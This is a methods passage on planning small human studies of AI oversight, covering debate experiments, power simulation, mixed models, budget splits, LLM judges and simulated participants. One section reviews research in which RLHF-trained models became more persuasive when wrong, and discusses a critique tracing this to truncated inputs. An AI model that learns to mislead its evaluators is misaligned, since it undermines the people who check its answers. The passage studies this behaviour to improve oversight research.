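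The strategy helps little when people know almost nothing. Participants scored 55% on two-option questions, which means they knew about 10% of the answers. If they had answered those questions themselves and relied on the model for the rest, they would have scored about 78%, only slightly above the model's 75%. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and the newer one is the better guide to supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. This explanation doesn't cover the story questions, where Bowman and colleagues also found a gain. People may have helped there in another way, such as by checking the text.

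Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference that was not significant in the planned tests. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong (p < 0.001). Those are the cases where an oversight method most needs to help, so the finding is worth retesting in a new study with that analysis as the main test.

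In a second experiment, with more time and better resources, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

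In the group without suggestions, individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points. If each person's 48 answers had been independent, chance would have produced about 6 points. The scores were so similar because people mostly followed the model and so got close to its score. Ten other people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. With only ten people, the confidence interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%, so the experiment can't establish whether the AI's answers helped or hurt.

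The second experiment also contains something close to a rerun, because Recchia and colleagues collected the data in two waves. Among the first 67 people, those who got the suggestions did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). Among the next 39, they did slightly better (75% against 74%). The difference between the waves might be due to changes in payment and instructions, or to chance. If Recchia and colleagues had stopped after the first wave, they could have reported that AI guidance makes people worse at checking AI.

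### A fault in the training, not the human study

An experiment can collect human data carefully and still be flawed in the material it gives people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot, comparing models before and after this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The study gave 35 freelancers three minutes to decide whether the model's answer to a question about a story was right, and gave ten students ten minutes to do the same for a programming problem.

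Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the story questions, and from 30% to 48% on the programming problems. A second version of the story experiment, with a different reward model, gave a similar rise.

The human evaluation was well designed for its size. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on answers from before and after the model's training, which avoids treating one person's repeated judgments as independent. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two story experiments (p = 0.003 for each) and for nine of the ten students (p = 0.049).

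The paper's importance also depends on its claim that the effect emerged from a standard training process, with nothing in it designed to produce deception. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined that process in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They first reran the original code for one of the story experiments and reproduced the training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

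Then they found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o's judgments, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story and couldn't tell which answers were right, so the model being trained could learn little except how to sound convincing.

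Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories for both models, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the cause, they put the missing-text fault back and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories. But with the fault restored, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

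The later work did not repeat the human evaluation, and it corrected only one of the three training setups. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong, and only a test with human evaluators can show whether this happens. In the programming experiment, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problems, but nobody has tested how much that affected the results.

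Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real supervisors often lack time to check a long document, and that judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't see the story either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The reply is only partly convincing. Judges in the debate experiments had verified quotations and an opponent to point out errors, and the reward model had neither. The paper doesn't mention the missing text, so its readers couldn't have known that the claim about standard training depended on it. A narrower claim still holds, which is that if developers reward answers that neither the model nor the grader can check, people may come to accept more of the wrong ones. That could easily happen by accident, as it did here.

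More evaluators would not have revealed the fault. With 3,500 people instead of 35, the estimated rise in accepted errors would have been about ten times as precise, but the stories would still have stopped after 482 tokens. For a claim about what training does to models, the relevant sample is the three trained models, however many people judge their answers. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when they looked at those answers and saw that the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time in any one training run.

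## Designing a study within a small budget

A researcher with money for 400 answers can avoid many of the faults of earlier studies by making the main decisions in order. They state the claim and the population, choose the smallest effect that would matter, simulate the planned analysis, divide the budget between people and items, preregister, run the study, and report every participant. They will sometimes have to return to an earlier step, usually because the budget is too small for the claim.

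### The claim and the smallest effect

The claim "debate helps people supervise AI" is too vague to test. A testable version is that freelance fact-checkers with an hour of training judge more science questions correctly after a debate between two copies of a named model than after a consultancy with the same model. This version specifies whom to recruit, which questions to sample and what to compare debate with.

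The 5-point gain from earlier can serve as the smallest effect that matters, but it also has to be realistic. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest thinking about how an effect varies between people before settling on its average. If half the judges follow the arguments closely and gain 10 points, while the rest skim them and gain nothing, the average gain is 5 points. A researcher who planned for an average gain of 15 points would have to believe that the attentive half gain 30.

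Researchers can also choose the significance threshold. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues give the example of a study of 75 people designed to detect a correlation of 0.30, which reaches 80% power if the researcher raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.071. A higher threshold is reasonable when missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, provided the researcher sets it before seeing the data.

### Simulating the planned analysis

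Suppose 40 judges each answer ten questions, five after a debate and five after a consultancy, and every question appears once with each method. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher writes a short program to estimate power by simulation, as described earlier. The program gives each simulated judge a random skill level and its own benefit from debate, which averages 5 points across judges, and gives each question a random difficulty.

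The researcher then sets every judge's benefit to zero and runs the program again. About 5% of results should now be significant, and a much higher share means the analysis doesn't suit the design.

The planned analysis here is a mixed model, which in the statistical language R looks like this:

`correct ~ method + half + (1 + method | judge) + (1 | question)`

The first two terms estimate the average gap between methods and any change between the first and second half of the session. The judge term lets people differ in skill and in how much debate helps them, and the question term lets questions differ in difficulty. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that the model can't also estimate how much the benefit of debate varies between questions, because with one answer per question under each method, that variation is indistinguishable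 from random error. They also recommend coding the two methods as equal and opposite numbers, such as −0.5 and 0.5. If the codes are 0 and 1, the estimated variation in skill describes only the method coded 0.

With few judges, the model-fitting software often fails to converge, or it estimates that judges don't vary at all. A zero estimate from a handful of judges is weak evidence that they are alike. The researcher should first check the data for coding errors and try another fitting algorithm, which leaves the model unchanged. If the problem remains, the researcher should drop the model's correlation between judges' skill and their benefit from debate.

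If the model still fails, the researcher can calculate the gap between methods for each judge and run a paired t-test on the 40 gaps. This works here because each judge has different questions. If all the judges shared the same ten, the test would ignore the variation between questions. Dropping the judges' individual benefits from the model is a worse solution, because it assumes that debate helps every judge equally and can make the result look too certain. A Bayesian model will usually run, but with four judges its result depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions about how much judges vary.

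### Dividing 400 answers

Suppose that people account for 10% of the variance in answers, items for 20% and everything else for 70%. The earlier variance formula gives the uncertainty of an average for different ways of collecting the 400 answers. The last column assumes an average accuracy of 75%.

| Design | People | Items | Remainder | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, same 100 items | 0.0250 | 0.0020 | 0.00175 | 0.029 | 7.3 points |
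| 40 people, same 10 items | 0.0025 | 0.0200 | 0.00175 | 0.024 | 6.7 points |
| 40 people in 4 groups, 10 items per group | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.00175 | 0.009 | 4.2 points |
| 40 people, 10 different items each | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.00175 | 0.005 | 3.0 points |

The remainder is the same in every row because each design collects 400 answers. The first design is imprecise because it has only four people, and the second because it has only ten items. Items vary twice as much as people, but the second design is still slightly more precise because it has two and a half times as many items as the first has people. The last design avoids both problems because it has many people and many items.

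Adding participants can't make up for having only ten shared items, since the standard error would stay above 6 points even with a million people. Judd and colleagues show that giving each person different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of answers per person stays the same. But that design needs 400 items, each with a reliable answer key. The grouped design in the third row needs only 40 and still removes most of the problem.

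The best split between people and items per person also depends on cost, because a new person usually costs more than another answer from someone already trained. If recruiting and training a person costs as much as c answers, the most efficient number of different items per person is √(c × 0.9/0.1), where 0.9 is the variance within people and 0.1 is the variance between them. When c is 20, that is about 13 items per person.

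### Using each person in both conditions

A comparison is usually more precise when each person uses both methods, because differences in general skill cancel out. Suppose the benefit of debate varies between judges with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the 40 judges use both methods and each question appears once with each method, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, and the study has 80% power to detect a gap of 11 points. If each judge uses only one method, the detectable gap rises to 17 points, and detecting an 11-point gap with the same power would take about 95 judges.

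Judd and colleagues warn that when people see both conditions, the first may affect their responses in the second, or they may guess the purpose of the study. For example, a judge who learns from debates that the model invents quotations will be warier of a consultant afterward. If the first condition is likely to change how people approach the second, as it would for novices learning laboratory work, each person should see only one.

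To balance the order, the researcher randomly assigns half the judges to start with debate and half with consultancy, and rotates the questions so that each set appears equally often with each method and in each half. If practice adds 6 points to everyone's second half, debate looks 6 points too weak among those who started with it and 6 points too strong among the rest, and the two errors cancel unless judges learn more from one method than from the other. The researcher can check for this by comparing only the first halves, but that comparison has a standard error of about 7 points, so the researcher could detect only a large problem.

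Even the better design can't reliably detect the 5-point gain the researcher cares about. Doing so would take about 195 judges with ten answers each. The researcher can look for more money, collaborate with another laboratory, or present the study as an estimate with a margin of about 8 points either way.

### Stopping early

A sequential design lets a researcher check the results partway through and stop if they are already clear. Testing at the 0.05 level both halfway and at the end would produce false positives 8.3% of the time. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using a stricter threshold at each check. With two checks, a threshold of 0.029 keeps the overall rate at 5%.

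To keep 80% power for an 11-point gap, the study needs a maximum of about 44 judges instead of 40. If the gap is real, the study has a 46% chance of stopping halfway, so it will use about 34 judges on average. If debate has no effect, it will nearly always use all 44. The O'Brien-Fleming method, another common choice, uses p-value thresholds of about 0.005 halfway and 0.048 at the end. It rarely stops early, but it barely increases the maximum sample.

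A study that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect. Halfway through, the observed gap must be about 12 points to pass Pocock's threshold, so if the study stops there, even a true gap of 5 points would appear as 12 or more. A researcher who mainly wants a good estimate should stop when the confidence interval reaches a planned width, since that rule depends much less on whether the result is favorable.

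### Preregistering and running the study

The simulation makes preregistration easier, because the researcher has already written the analysis code and can attach it. The registration should also state the main outcome, the number of people and items, the rules for excluding anyone, the dates or sample sizes at which the researcher will check the results, and what they will do if the model fails to converge. A rule such as "exclude anyone who answers more than half the questions in under 20 seconds, in either condition" leaves much less room for later choices than "exclude careless participants."

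Before launch, a colleague should complete the whole task on the screen participants will use. This could reveal problems that wouldn't show up in the statistical analysis, such as a missing passage or a broken link. Two or three outsiders can then try it while the researcher watches, and the researcher should exclude their answers from the main data. A computer should assign people to conditions, and the researcher should record everyone who starts, including those who quit after one question.

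If the plan has to change during the study, for example because the model used in the debates becomes unavailable, the researcher should record the date, explain the change and report the results from before and after it separately.

### Having AI rate everything and people rate some

When participants are raters, researchers can use AI to get more information from their ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which an AI model rates every item and people rate a random subset. Suppose the AI model rates 2,000 chatbot answers and calls 80% of them safe. On the subset that people also rate, the AI model calls 82% safe and people call 75% safe. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts the 7-point difference from 80% and estimates that people would call 73% of all the answers safe.

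The correction works even if the AI model is biased, because the researcher chose the subset at random. How many human ratings it saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. If T human ratings would have been enough without AI and the AI model rates N items, the number of human ratings required is:

n = N / (1 + (N/T − 1)/(1 − R²))

The table shows the result when T is 200.

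| R² | Human ratings needed with 2,000 AI ratings | Minimum with unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.09 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

An R² of 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.84 between AI and human ratings. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R² of only 0.09, so using the AI model would barely reduce the number of human ratings needed. The researcher usually has to estimate R² from a pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.3, the 65 human ratings will be equivalent to only about 92, not 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

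The researcher can also ask people to rate more of the items that the AI model rates less accurately. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both halves equally would take about 101, so the plan saves only about seven ratings.

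Kim's method treats the human rating as correct and assumes one rater per item. If a single expert supplies all 65 ratings, the result estimates how that expert would rate 2,000 answers. The AI ratings can't reduce the uncertainty about whether other experts would agree.

### Replacing participants with simulated ones

Some researchers go further and ask a model to play the participants. The best evidence for this comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments that had originally involved 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, but the predictions consistently overestimated effect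 sizes.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyzed 156 effects from that archive. GPT-4's prediction was statistically equivalent to the human result for 58 of them, within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. But for 42 of the 58, the human effect was so small that a prediction of no effect would have passed the same test. GPT-4 did have some predictive ability, since it passed for 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatment would have done so for fewer than two.

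Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Telling people how many others support action on climate change shifted their beliefs about public opinion by 0.351 standard deviations, but it shifted the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. GPT-4 had exaggerated effects and Sonnet understated this one, so a researcher can't correct simulated results by shrinking them all by a fixed proportion.

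A "digital twin" is a simulation of one real person, based on that person's earlier answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can predict an average without predicting who differs from it. In one experiment, the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, but within each version of the wording, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. Across 12 experiments the median correlation was 0.028, and even the highest, 0.26, would add only as much precision as 7% more people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a higher average correlation, 0.20, across 164 outcomes, but a correlation of that size explains only 4% of the variance.

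Even very large simulated samples have only modestly reduced the number of human answers a study needs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that added 100,000 predicted answers to 10,000 human ones and gained at most the precision of 11,275 human answers. It also cites a replication project in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

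Simulated participants are especially risky for questions about how people differ. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Simulated raters with those faults would misrepresent how much people disagree about safety.

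Oversight experiments test whether people notice a model's mistakes, and an AI judge standing in for them may notice different ones. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations helped AI judges far more than they helped people. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the explanations worked well.

Simulation is more useful for planning a study than for replacing one. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, and recommends simulation for choosing which treatments to test on people. A researcher with ten possible debate formats could simulate all ten and test the best two on people, though this could discard a good format, particularly if the differences are small. For researchers who want to combine human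 answers with predicted ones, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps divide a budget between the two.

### When only a dozen experts exist

For some topics, no budget will buy more than a dozen qualified people. Suppose 12 virologists each answer 50 questions with an AI tool and 50 without it, and their accuracy changes by these amounts in percentage points:

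24, 20, 18, 16, 12, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 0, −8

The average gain is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16. Reporting all 12 gains lets readers check that no single participant accounts for the result. The average is 8.7 points without the highest gain and 11.6 without the lowest.

The individual gains are little evidence that the tool helps some experts more than others, or that it harmed the last one. If the tool raised everyone's accuracy from 75% to 85%, chance alone would give the 12 gains a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the observed standard deviation is 9.

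The researcher should report the estimate and its interval first, rather than whether the result is statistically significant. A result with an interval from −2 to 16 would not be significant, but it would rule out large harm and leave a useful gain possible.

A narrower claim may also be enough. If these 12 people are the whole team that will use the tool, they are the population, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions. The conclusion that the tool helped these reviewers on questions like these is then well supported, though concluding that it helps virologists in general would require a sample that represents them.

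Several laboratories can also pool their experts. Three groups of 12, with the same questions and procedure, would narrow the interval to about 3 points on either side if the effect is the same everywhere. Before anyone collects data, the laboratories should agree on the protocol and commit to sharing all their results. Otherwise, laboratories with disappointing results may drop out, which would make the pooled estimate too high. Three laboratories are too few to measure how much the effect varies between them, so the report should show each laboratory's result as well as the pooled estimate.

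### Reporting checklist

A report of a small study should include:

- the claim, the population it covers, and how the researchers found the people who took part
- the smallest effect that would matter and the smallest the study could detect with 80% power
- the number of people, items and answers in each condition, and who answered which items
- the order of the conditions and how the researchers assigned it
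- the dated registration, with every departure from it
- everyone who started, the reason for each exclusion, and the main result with those people included
- the estimate in its original units, with a confidence interval that allows for variation between people and between items
- each participant's results, without names
- the name and version of any AI model that took part, rated answers or simulated people, and the number of human answers behind each conclusion
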